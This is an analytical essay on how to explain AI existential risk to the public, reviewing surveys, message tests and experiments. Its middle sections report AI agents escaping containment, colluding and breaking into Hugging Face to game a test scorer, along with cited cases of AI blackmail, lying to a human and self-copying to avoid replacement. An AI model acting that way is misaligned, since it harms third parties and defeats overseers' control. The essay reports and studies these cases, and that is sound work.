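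A speaker explaining existential risk has the opposite problem, because Denise may take "involved at every stage" to mean "in control at every stage". Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* shows how easily the definition can be used as an objection. It calls language models "sophisticated pattern-matching engines" that amount to "prediction without steering", and argues that the parts of an AI agent that set goals and make plans are ordinary software that engineers can understand. But in an agent like the one that booked Denise's train, the model chooses each step and the ordinary software carries it out.

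FrameWorks conducted its surveys before such agents were common, when it was reasonable to treat "AI does not need human input" as a simple misconception. Its supplement dates the surveys to between July 2022 and March 2023, although its account of the order of the work suggests that some came later. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, and other agents have turned plain requests into experiments at the laboratory in Shanghai. "Finding patterns" still describes what these agents' models learned to do in training, but it would not lead Denise to expect a break-in. FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a guide from August, extends the definition to say that AI uses the patterns to make predictions or support decisions, which still leaves a person to make the decision and act on it.

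FrameWorks is right that people were responsible for those agents, since people built them and ran the test. But the owner of a dog is also responsible for it after it has slipped its lead. A definition could make both points:

> AI is a computer program that finds patterns in huge amounts of data. People choose the data and decide how to train the program, but they can't fully predict what it will do. Some AI systems now carry out long tasks without anyone approving each step. An AI system doesn't have to be conscious to do something nobody wanted.

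This takes a little over 20 seconds. Nobody has tested it. A good test would ask people whether AI is conscious and whether its makers can always stop it. People given FrameWorks' definition might do better on the first question and worse on the second.

### Human-like words and a warning

The August guide also advises against saying that AI "thinks", "decides" or "knows", or describing it as if it had intentions. Following this advice would make instrumental convergence very awkward to explain. Instead of saying that an AI might try to stay switched on, a speaker would have to say something like "the system's outputs may tend to prevent shutdown", which Denise would probably find hard to follow.

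The New York University experiment in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* suggests that the verbs matter less than FrameWorks fears. Between January and May 2026, 815 Americans with no background in computing read seven or eight pages about AI and answered questions before and after. Most read neutral articles about either language models or the systems that recommend films and products. Half of these articles used human-like wording, stating for example that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do". The other half stated that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind the models.

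The researchers compared 13 outcomes, including views on who is to blame when AI does harm, whether people could lose control of it and whether it will replace doctors. They used Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the results than another. For opinions of AI's effect on society, the results were about eight times as probable if the wording made no difference as if it did. When the researchers combined the results for the two kinds of technology, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. For language models alone, the result on losing control was also inconclusive.

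One session can't rule out a gradual effect from years of headlines about what AI "wants". It also can't show whether it helps to say outright that AI isn't conscious, since it tested word choice rather than explicit claims about AI. Human-like wording may even be easier to follow, though the evidence is slight. The researchers excluded people who did badly on a reading quiz, which removed 25 of the 200 who read the human-like articles about language models and 38 of the 200 who read the plain ones. If the wording made no difference, a gap at least that wide would appear about 7 percent of the time, and there was no such gap for the articles about recommendations.

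Another 97 people read a packet of warnings about AI, and their opinions did change. The table shows their average answers on five-point scales and, for comparison, the average change in the four groups that read neutral articles.

| Question | Before the warning | After | Change | Change after neutral articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is AI good for society? | 2.25 | 1.85 | −0.40 | +0.10 |
| Can testing make AI safe? | 2.17 | 1.85 | −0.32 | +0.19 |
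| Could people lose control of AI? | 3.21 | 3.07 | −0.14 | −0.54 |

A fall of 0.40 is equivalent to two in five readers moving one step towards a negative view while the rest stay put. The Bayes factor for that change was about 147,000, so it almost certainly wasn't luck, though that doesn't mean the change was large.

The question about society had the same wording both times, but the questions in the other two rows changed. After reading, people judged stronger claims about control, such as that humans may be unable to turn off advanced AI. Agreement fell in every group, probably because the claims were stronger, but it fell least among those who had read the warning. The researchers looked only at the change within that group and found it inconclusive. The comparison with the neutral articles suggests that the warning made people more concerned about losing control, although the researchers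 didn't test this.

The packet combined an overview of catastrophic risks, a newspaper article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google and Anthropic's account of AI models that resorted to blackmail in simulations, so the experiment can't show whether people responded to the argument, Hinton's fame or the blackmail. Readers of such alarming material could also guess what answers the researchers expected, and the researchers didn't ask them again a week later.

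## Expert warnings and real incidents as reasons to believe

Denise can't check for herself whether an AI's goals could go wrong, but she can ask whether people who understand the technology are worried and whether anything like this has already happened.

### Whether citing experts works

ControlAI starts its briefings with expert warnings. García Martínez shows parliamentarians the 2023 statement and its signatories. If an adviser from a campaign group told them that AI could cause extinction, she expects they would ask "How so?", and she doubts the adviser would have the standing to answer convincingly. Some parliamentarians read the list and remark, "Oh, there's even Bill Gates." Others are uneasy that the heads of AI companies signed it. She tells them that she felt the same and wondered what was worrying these people, and then explains how companies make AI.

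She reports that this works, but she didn't test it by withholding the list from some parliamentarians and checking whether fewer of them signed ControlAI's own statement.

AI Impacts did compare expert opinion with other arguments, and it came last. Of the eleven texts in the largest poll, the one about experts did worst at raising people's estimates of the danger, worse even than the irrelevant text about music. Only about 45 people read each text, so this may have been bad luck. A reader of the results suggested another explanation. The text gave 5 percent as an example of the probability that experts put on extinction, but participants' first estimates averaged 24 percent. Suppose they moved a tenth of the way towards the experts' figure:

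$$24 - 0.1 \times (24 - 5) = 22.1$$

That fall of 1.9 points would be larger than the average rise of 1.3 points that the real arguments produced.

A number like this can also alarm people. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads one of Anthropic's safety teams, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 percent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compares this to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The comparison explains why people were shocked, but Boeing could base its figure on millions of flights, while Hubinger's is a personal judgement about something that has never happened. Denise might find 10 percent terrifying if she had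 assumed the people building AI thought it was safe, or reassuring if she had guessed 40. A speaker could ask for her estimate before mentioning anyone else's.

In July 2026, the message-testing firm Engagious ran dial tests with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, members of a focus group turn a dial to rate a message second by second. Participants heard a script that gave warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as a reason to take catastrophe seriously. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this argument fairly convincing and conservatives didn't. Participants supported the script's six policies, such as a "kill switch" for turning off AI in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

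ControlAI's experience may differ from the other two results because it was asking politicians to take a public position, and politicians have good reason to care who else has taken it. Denise doesn't have to defend her opinion to voters. A list of famous names might persuade her to keep listening without making the danger seem more real.

Company heads may also be the wrong experts to cite. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Yet The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about half of the 2,064 adults in a Politico poll that month thought AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say. Another 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing. Someone can believe that Altman is sincere and still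 not trust him. The Politico poll also found that 60 percent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 70 percent of Harris voters. The conservatives in the July groups may therefore have objected more to the people giving the warnings than to the warnings themselves, although the poll came two months later, after a great deal of news.

### Whether the warnings are marketing

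An AI company can gain from frightening people. Investors told Axios that talk of extinction was, if anything, good for business, because such a dangerous product forces companies and governments to spend money on AI to defend themselves. "That's what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow," said one analyst in Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026), referring to the tour a company makes to court investors before selling shares to the public. Hubinger gave his 10 percent estimate weeks before Anthropic was due to do that. Some investors feared that the warnings could backfire if they led the White House to take a share of the company.

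Critics disagree about what the warnings are meant to achieve. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* argues that the warnings drew politicians' attention away from laws the companies disliked. The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria* treats Coxon's warning as a pitch for more regulation. Both could be right about different people, but the objection that people give these warnings only for their own benefit is weaker if critics can't agree on what the benefit is.

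Denise doesn't have to settle what anyone's motives are. She needs to ask how often the makers of a technology would warn about it if it were safe. Suppose that 10 in every 100 new technologies are very dangerous, and that the makers warn about 6 of those 10. If they also warn about 18 of the 90 safe ones for publicity, a warning should raise her estimate from 10 percent to 25:

$$\frac{6}{6 + 18} = 0.25$$

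If they warn about 54 of the safe ones, she should stay at 10 percent, because 6 divided by 60 is 0.1. The warning then gives her no evidence either way, even if everything in it is true.

García Martínez has two replies for parliamentarians who suspect hype. The first is that scientists without a company to promote, including Bengio, have given the same warning, and Hinton left Google to speak about it. The second is that some employees were willing to give up shares worth millions of dollars to speak. These are good replies because few people would give up that much money to spread a warning they didn't believe. But they are evidence of sincerity, and sincere people can be wrong, including those who join a safety team, who were often worried before they arrived.

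A warning deserves more weight when the speaker gives something up by making it. According to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026), Anthropic suggested in June 2026 that the world might benefit from slower AI development, but made this conditional on its competitors agreeing and on some way to enforce the agreement. The suggestion therefore committed the company to very little. That doesn't make it insincere, since one company slowing down alone might only hand the lead to another.

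Denise should also be careful about counting warnings. Coxon's post got over 100 million views in a few days. A nearly identical one by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, got 6.1 million. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) suggests that the public was readier to listen because it had since turned against data centres. He also describes information cascades, in which people copy one another instead of using their own judgement. Suppose Denise finds the argument slightly unconvincing but sees that two other drivers have signed a petition about it. She assumes they know something she doesn't and signs too. The next driver sees three signatures, although Denise's adds no information about AI. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so Coxon's larger audience is no reason to believe him more than Leike.

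Warnings can lead even people who don't believe them to support intervention. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport says he doesn't believe in the danger that Anthropic's employees describe. He still wants somebody to intervene, because people who say they would run such a risk strike him as "far too weird" to act reasonably.

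### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could break into software, and had reduced their safeguards for the purpose. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart began exchanging messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. (METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems.)

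In its second round of dial tests, in August, Engagious replaced the warnings by Musk, Altman and Amodei with a plain account of the break-in. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. In July, they had regarded catastrophe as conjecture, and some had suspected fearmongering, but Engagious reported that they no longer found it implausible in August. The firm had expected worries about jobs, privacy and harm to children to make people take catastrophic risks seriously, but those worries hadn't been enough in July. It concluded that people also needed a real example of harm.

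This fits García Martínez's experience that real examples of worrying behaviour help people who have only seen a chatbot do small jobs. A real example is also easy to believe, because Denise needs much less imagination to picture something that happened last month than to picture a forecast.

The evidence is still weak. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" but gives neither dial scores nor the number of participants. Focus groups are usually small, and their members hear one another's reactions, so one horrified person can influence the others. The firm also rewrote other parts of the script. It replaced the claim that AI is making people dumber, which users didn't believe about themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. A more convincing opening could have made people more receptive to everything after it. Participants also rated a script optimistic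 about AI, and found many of its promises hard to believe, but no group heard an unrelated script as a control.

A small experiment could confirm a large effect. Researchers could randomly assign people to read the warnings, the account of the break-in, both, or something irrelevant. If the break-in raised estimates by 5 points more than the irrelevant text, each group would need only about 63 people, or about 250 in all, half as many as answered AI Impacts' largest poll. A difference of 1.3 points would require about 930 people per group. These figures again assume that changes in people's estimates have a standard deviation of 10 points.

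National polls give a rough idea of whether the news changed opinion. In a late September Quinnipiac poll, 53 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. That was little changed from March, although the break-in and Coxon's resignation had happened in between. The question wasn't about extinction, and many people may not have heard about the break-in. Asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to do harm, and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own. So a speaker may find that Denise still fears hackers more than the software.

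### When the news sounds like a film

Participants in the August groups mentioned *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Maximum Overdrive*, *Mission: Impossible*, *I, Robot*, *Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. The new script included an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction and Hollywood, which encouraged such references. Engagious thinks this gave people a familiar reference point.

Sounding like science fiction usually weakens the argument. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 survey, a few people dismissed the *Statement on AI Risk* because they thought the fear came from films. A speaker can answer that objection before anyone raises it by admitting the resemblance and then describing something that really happened. The admission may have helped in August, but Engagious added it at the same time as the break-in, so its groups' reactions can't be attributed to either one alone. People who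 knew the details also noticed the resemblance. A reporter for Fortune (2026) called a printed report of the incident "my strange, stapled sci-fi novel" while reading it on the underground.

Films, however, give the wrong explanation for why machines might do harm. In *Maximum Overdrive*, trucks and other machines come to life and attack people. If Denise pictures that, she will find it easier to believe that computers can do harm, but she will think they have to be angry first. The agents in METR's account were more like a pupil who breaks into the staff room to find out how the teacher marks the exam. Some of them noted that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway. Since nobody thinks the pupil hates the school, a speaker could use this comparison to explain that computers can do harm without being angry.

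### What the break-in is evidence for

The break-in supports some parts of the argument much better than others.

| Part of the argument | What the break-in adds |
|---|---|
| AI may outperform people at most mental tasks | Little, since breaking into computers is only one kind of work |
| Training doesn't fix an AI's goals | A lot, since OpenAI found that unwanted cheating grew more common during training |
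| The goals may differ from ours | Some, since the agents sought a passing score by means OpenAI didn't want |
| Different goals lead to the same sub-goals | Some, since agents collected access and passwords beyond what their own tasks needed |
| AI could act on the world | Some, since the agents got into another company's computers, but controlled no machinery |
| People could fail to stop it | Evidence on both sides |

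The last row is the most disputed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) admits that in late May one of its teams had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but that the people who led the response to a related problem in early July didn't know about the messages. The attack on Hugging Face wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and METR couldn't find out why they ended. OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the attack until 20 July. This suggests that people can be slow to notice such problems.

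But OpenAI then locked away the model mainly responsible, delayed training its most advanced systems and tightened its safeguards. Kraus expected early trouble to make people more cautious in this way, so a critic of the argument can cite the same incident. The incident also provides no evidence that agents would keep a goal for years, or that a disaster would leave no survivors. Those parts of the argument still depend on reasoning that Denise would have to follow or take on trust.

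She has to take the incident on trust too. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they relied on AI agents to analyse it, though they say these agents are often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from their report. But Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI said its models were responsible, so both companies have confirmed that it happened, which nobody can do for a forecast about superintelligence.

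The details a speaker leaves out also matter. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has told television audiences that GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, hired a human to solve a puzzle meant to keep robots off a website, and lied to him about having poor eyesight. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) points out that Harari left out the researchers' role. They had told the model to hire somebody, given it a false name and a credit card, and helped it when it lost track. Hinton told an audience about a chatbot that copied itself to avoid being replaced. According to Quanta, researchers in a similar experiment had ordered the chatbot to achieve its goal "at all cost".

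When Quanta asked Hinton about this, he replied that an AI that can form sub-goals will work out that it needs to survive, an argument known as instrumental convergence. That may be true, but it is an argument about what AI would do, and he had presented the story as proof that an AI had already done it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected that someone sent to fetch a coffee doesn't try to acquire all the world's resources first. But people have many other goals that restrain them, and whether an AI would have such goals is part of the dispute.

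Quanta called such stories "marketing copy" in April. The break-in is harder to dismiss, because OpenAI says that no human directed the agents to do what they did. But OpenAI had asked them to break into software as a test, and a speaker who omits that would be repeating Harari's mistake. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, likewise separates what the models did from what the surrounding system permitted. This version takes about half a minute and keeps the awkward details:

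In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AIs could break into software, and had turned down their safeguards to do so. The AIs were supposed to work alone and offline. Hundreds of them contacted each other, got online and broke into another company's computers, although nobody had told them to. They seem to have been trying to find out how the test was marked. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own AIs had done it.

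Listeners who accept all of this can still disagree about what to do. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and promised stronger safeguards. One of the investigators wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that it might be the last warning shot we get. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said the incident proved his company's long-held belief that companies shouldn't work on safety in secret and that every defender needs broad access to AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

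American lawmakers also cited the break-in as a reason for a bill they had already drafted. On 23 July, a Democrat and a Republican introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. The bill would make companies report certain serious events, but only if they happened outside structured testing. The break-in began inside a test, so OpenAI might not have had to report it.

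## Which themes and emotions move people

Someone asking people to sign a petition about AI has to choose a subject to open with, such as illustrators who have lost work, children who confide in chatbots, or human extinction. They also have to decide how frightening to be. Researchers have compared some of these choices, but mostly by surveying people a few minutes after they encounter a message.

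### Jobs at the top, extinction at the bottom

Philip Trippenbach and colleagues compared themes directly in a MaxDiff test of 18 messages, which 1,063 Americans took on 20 and 21 October 2025. Trippenbach works at the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to press governments for rules on AI.

| Theme | How its messages did |
|---|---|
| Jobs | Best overall |
| Children | Also very well, and the most consistently |
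| Weapons of mass destruction | Modestly |
| Inequality; mental health | People more often picked them as least compelling |
| Existential risk | Worst overall |

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that people respond to dangers that feel concrete and immediate. The result for weapons of mass destruction doesn't fit this conclusion very well. Few Americans have any experience of such weapons, but messages about them beat messages about inequality and mental health, which many people deal with every day. The researchers suggest that wars in the news had put weapons on people's minds.

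Three messages are also very few to represent a theme. Mental health did badly mainly because of one message, in which someone says AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. The other two averaged about zero, meaning people picked them as best and worst about equally often. One weak message could have lowered the score for existential risk in the same way, though that probably wouldn't be enough to explain why it came last. Existential risk also ranked fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's summary calls it the lowest theme in every group.

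Concern about jobs doesn't guarantee action. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain.

A survey from the same month used a different list of worries and produced a different ranking. For *What's scaring people about AI?*, Travis M. asked 403 Americans to rate 16 concerns from 0 (not at all concerned) to 4 (extremely concerned). Misinformation came first, followed by scams and authoritarian control, none of which was among the six themes in the MaxDiff test. Jobs came fourth, superintelligence thirteenth and relationships with AI companions fifteenth.

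Every concern except the suffering of AI systems had an average rating above 2 ("somewhat concerned"), even superintelligence, which was near the bottom. On a rating scale, Denise can say she is very worried about both her nephew's job and extinction. MaxDiff makes her choose, so a worry she takes seriously can still come last.

Trippenbach and colleagues report that around 60 percent of people in various polls are concerned about losing control of AI. In the Seismic Foundation's June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, 57 percent were concerned about jobs. The three-point gap means little because the questions differed, but people evidently worry about extinction without being told that it is their top priority. These rankings predate the break-in at Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation, and nobody has repeated them since.

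### Whether people avoid thinking about death

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three psychological reasons why messages about extinction do badly. People avoid thinking about their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they find it hard to engage with a danger that has no connection to their lives. Psychologists have tested these tendencies in other settings, but the MaxDiff test didn't measure any of them, and Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that applying them to AI is "inferential".

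The idea about death comes from terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defend their self-esteem and existing beliefs. If Denise hears that everyone will die, she might protect herself by deciding that the speaker is a crank. If people react this way, a frightening article about AI should tend to backfire, or at least do worse than a hopeful one.

Johanna Roniger compared such articles in her master's dissertation at Oxford, though she wasn't testing this theory. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or none. All three explained that AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or by escaping human control. The fear version described only the dangers, the hope version emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed version moved from fear to hope.

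| Outcome | Result compared with reading nothing |
|---|---|
| How high people rated the risk | Fear raised it most, then mixed, then hope |
| Support for a federal agency to regulate AI | All three raised it, with no clear difference between them |
| Support for a six-month pause in some AI development | Fear raised it most |
| Intention to read or talk more about the risks | Fear and hope both raised it slightly |

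Among people who read nothing, 2 percent rated existential risk "extremely high" on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 9 percent of those who read the fear article. If the groups were equal in size, that is about 6 people compared with 27, and chance would produce a gap that wide less than one time in a thousand. People in the fear group were also a third as likely to call the risk "extremely low." So on average, people didn't respond to fear by dismissing the danger.

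This is evidence against the simplest version of the theory, but the paid participants had agreed to read whatever they were given. Avoidance might mean scrolling past the headline, which this experiment couldn't detect.

The effect of the emotions themselves is less clear. Roniger asked people how they had felt while reading and found that those who felt more afraid were more likely to support regulation. But she randomly assigned only the articles, so the fear may not have caused the support. A reader who was already worried about AI might both feel more afraid and want more regulation, even if the article had no effect on her.

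The articles differed in more than emotion. People found the fear article less credible, and the hope article made regulation seem more likely to work. Denise might support a new agency because she has read that such agencies can work, without feeling more hopeful. Roniger wrote only one article for each approach, so another frightening article might have done better or worse. She also tested many outcomes without firm predictions and advised caution about her results.

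She also noted that Republicans saw a higher risk but supported regulation less. Frightening them further might therefore do little to help a campaign for a new federal agency.

An older study also found that people became more worried after hearing about extinction. In 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory ran ten surveys, each with 50 people, in which Americans and Dutch people read a news article or watched a video about existential risk from AI. Before and afterwards, the group asked them to name the three most likely causes of human extinction. On average, 40 percent of participants either added AI to their list or moved it up, with a range of 26 to 64 percent depending on the article or video. Participants' average estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent. Videos had a larger effect than articles.

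That rise of 6.8 points is about five times the rise in the AI Impacts poll. Full news items may persuade people better than short texts, or the idea may have been newer to people in 2023. But the study had no control group, and a video about AI could easily bring AI to mind for the second list without convincing anyone.

Someone planning a similar project also objected to the study, not wanting to measure success by how many people had a new nightmare. A defender replied that nobody he knew wished they had never been told about climate change. That is a good argument for telling people about a real danger, but it doesn't justify exaggerating it. A study that measures only fear wouldn't show whether a warning was accurate or exaggerated.

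### Whether people need someone to picture

Trippenbach and colleagues base their explanation of personal connection on the self-reference effect, the finding that people remember information better when they relate it to themselves. Denise can relate to her nephew's lost work, but she can't relate as easily to an AI takeover, which nobody has lived through.

As evidence, the paper compares Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low, even after experts signed the *Statement on AI Risk*. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025. They then rose along with searches about suicides linked to chatbots, after news coverage of a 16-year-old's death. Parents could easily imagine such a loss, but we can't tell from the searches whether that explains their interest, since the coverage may just have mentioned regulation more often.

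The same example counts against the idea that people turn away from thoughts of death, because news of a teenager's suicide also reminds people of death. The news may remind them of another person's death rather than their own, but the search data can't be used to test this.

Trippenbach and colleagues also have to explain why *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, made the public more concerned about nuclear weapons, even though nuclear war would seem as remote from most people's lives as an AI takeover. They answer that people knew about Hiroshima and that millions remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. That could be right, but it is an explanation after the fact. If the film had not raised concern, they could have said that few viewers had ever seen a nuclear explosion.

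No experiment here has tested whether a personal connection would make extinction more compelling. The closest one tested whether describing a single victim makes people more concerned. Researchers wrote short stories about several dangers of AI, including biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about an individual and one with statistics about many people. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, said how concerned they were before and after reading one story.

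Concern rose after every story and ended 0.06 points higher among people who had read about an individual, as if 6 in every 100 of them had given an answer one point higher. The difference is small but probably real, since chance alone would produce one that large less than 2 percent of the time.

People also found the stories about individuals more vivid, and the researchers' analysis attributed most of the difference in worry to this. They considered another explanation, that a danger to one person might seem easier to control, and found no sign of it. But they didn't vary vividness separately from the number of victims, so something else about the individual stories could have made them both more vivid and more worrying.

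The most compelling story was about a victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed. It was the only one set in the future, so a story doesn't seem to need to be true to be compelling. But because the story is about misuse, Denise could finish it frightened of terrorists and still see no reason why an AI would resist its makers.

Extinction is hard to convey through one victim's story because everybody dies. A speaker could describe the last day of a nurse called Tom, but would have to invent how the AI killed him. If the details seemed silly, the story could hurt the speaker's credibility more than it moved the audience.

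The remaining explanation concerns exponential growth, in which a quantity keeps multiplying by the same factor. Suppose Denise gets a penny on the first day of the month, two pence on the second, and twice as much each day after that. On day 15 she gets £163.84, and on day 30 she gets

$$2^{29}\ \text{pence} \approx £5.4\ \text{million}$$

Most people guess far too low on questions like this, even educated people who know about the mistake. Trippenbach and colleagues think this mistake makes stories about AI that rapidly improves itself feel unrealistic.

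None of these studies asked participants to estimate exponential growth. Researchers could explain doubling to a randomly chosen half of the participants, then see whether that half found the argument more plausible. The explanation might not help much, since a person could understand doubling and still doubt that AI will keep doubling in ability, because many things grow for a while and then stop.

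People may also rank extinction last simply because they think it is less likely than losing their jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, found that people rated existential harms as less likely than immediate ones such as bias, misinformation and job losses. If Denise thinks that her nephew has already lost his work to AI and that the chance of extinction is 1 percent, she may reasonably find a petition about jobs more urgent.

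Hoes and Gilardi also asked people how large the impact of each kind of harm would be if it happened. People rated existential and immediate harms about the same, which is odd, since human extinction would include the loss of every job. Perhaps people give high ratings to any serious harm, or perhaps they don't take the word "extinction" literally. Speakers may achieve more by explaining how extinction could happen than by repeating how terrible it would be.

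Rethink Priorities also suggests that comparing AI with other threats may provoke a backlash from people who care more about those threats, but warns that its survey can't show whether this happened. MaxDiff could make the problem worse, because people must choose between options that place extinction directly beside jobs and children.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

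Some critics think speakers shouldn't mention extinction even if it works, because it draws attention away from people AI is harming now. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that in 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Hoes and Gilardi tested part of this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Participants in the first and third experiments were American, and those in the second were half American and half British. They randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. One group saw five headlines, each with an opening paragraph, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group saw five about AI's immediate harms, a third saw good news about AI, and a fourth saw nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts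 would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's answers compared with seeing nothing. A dash means the experiment didn't include the question in that form.

| What people rated | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether AI could cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| Whether AI could cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
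| How likely immediate harms are (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| How large their impact would be (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If headlines about extinction distracted people, the last three rows should contain mostly negative numbers. Only one is negative, the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and about three or four would pass the usual test by chance even if the headlines had no effect. They therefore used a stricter test, which the −0.42 narrowly failed. Only the two increases in the top row and the +0.18 passed.

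The third experiment was larger and found no such fall. The unweighted average of the last row is a drop of about 0.15 on a ten-point scale. The experiments are therefore good evidence against a large distraction, but they can't rule out a slight one. The paper's title is worded more strongly than its results section, which reports no "consistent evidence" of distraction.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats the question as settled. That is fair if the question is whether five headlines about extinction will make Denise stop caring about deepfakes. But these ratings didn't force anybody to choose. Denise can give both dangers an 8, whereas a newspaper has only one front page, and a parliamentarian who spends 45 minutes hearing about extinction has less time to hear about deepfakes.

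*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments count against distraction in individuals, but considers it an open question whether funding, expertise and regulators' attention are diverted. Emma Hoes was also careful in the University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

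Comparing investment or news coverage before and after warnings about extinction wouldn't show whether the warnings caused any change. Swoboda and colleagues point out that ChatGPT could have caused the surges in both AI investment and concern about extinction. The two would then have risen together even if neither affected the other. A better study might follow legislators or newspapers over time and check whether those that began raising the risk of extinction did less about present harms than similar ones that didn't.

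### Whether to open with extinction

People who want governments to prevent an AI catastrophe disagree about whether to open with that goal when they address the public. Trippenbach and colleagues think campaigns should begin with jobs and children. They also want rules to prevent human extinction, but they think governments won't act until AI matters more to voters, who rank it below war, climate change and unemployment.

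They expect anger about present harms to produce rules that also help with larger dangers. Public anger about chatbots and suicide, for example, might lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, and laws that make companies pay for damage. An inspector who can demand tests for harm to teenagers might later demand tests for whether an AI resists shutdown. They compare this to environmental politics, where campaigns about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually merged.

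They admit that this might not happen. A government could respond to the suicides with age limits for chatbots and then move on, or companies could persuade people that the concern was a moral panic.

The opposing side thinks this outcome is quite likely. *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative*, a post from about 2023 whose author has since changed some of these views, describes a hypothetical law against AI that helps people make biological weapons. Companies comply by removing dangerous biology from the training data and keep building more capable systems, one of which later pursues a goal nobody intended. The law works as its supporters hoped but doesn't address the danger the campaigners cared about most.

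Changing the law afterwards might be harder than writing a better one at the start. Legislators would think they had solved the problem, and might feel misled when campaigners revealed that extinction had been their worry all along. The post adds that warnings about powerful weapons can make a government want the weapons. An official who hears that AI could break into any computer may decide that the country needs such an AI before anyone else gets one.

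One person replied to the post that flawed rules are still a useful start if AI improves slowly enough for people to correct them. He gave an example with made-up numbers. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that AI improves slowly, and that flawed rules then have a 50 percent chance of preventing disaster, but no chance if AI improves fast. They would succeed with probability

$$0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$$

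A plan with a 5 percent chance either way would do much worse. But someone who thinks fast improvement is nearly certain would get close to zero for the other plan from the same calculation, and would prefer the one with the 5 percent chance. Two people who both fear extinction can therefore prefer different campaigns.

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) argues that speakers also underestimate how willing people are to hear about extinction. At a dinner with an elected official, he encouraged the other guests to share their real fears. The boldest suggestion was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that he was more worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

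Soares also describes asking people to endorse his book with Yudkowsky. Of about seven national security professionals they approached, five praised it strongly and one gave a qualified statement. Most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book privately, but none would do so publicly at the time. People may have found it easier to talk about extinction in private than on the record.

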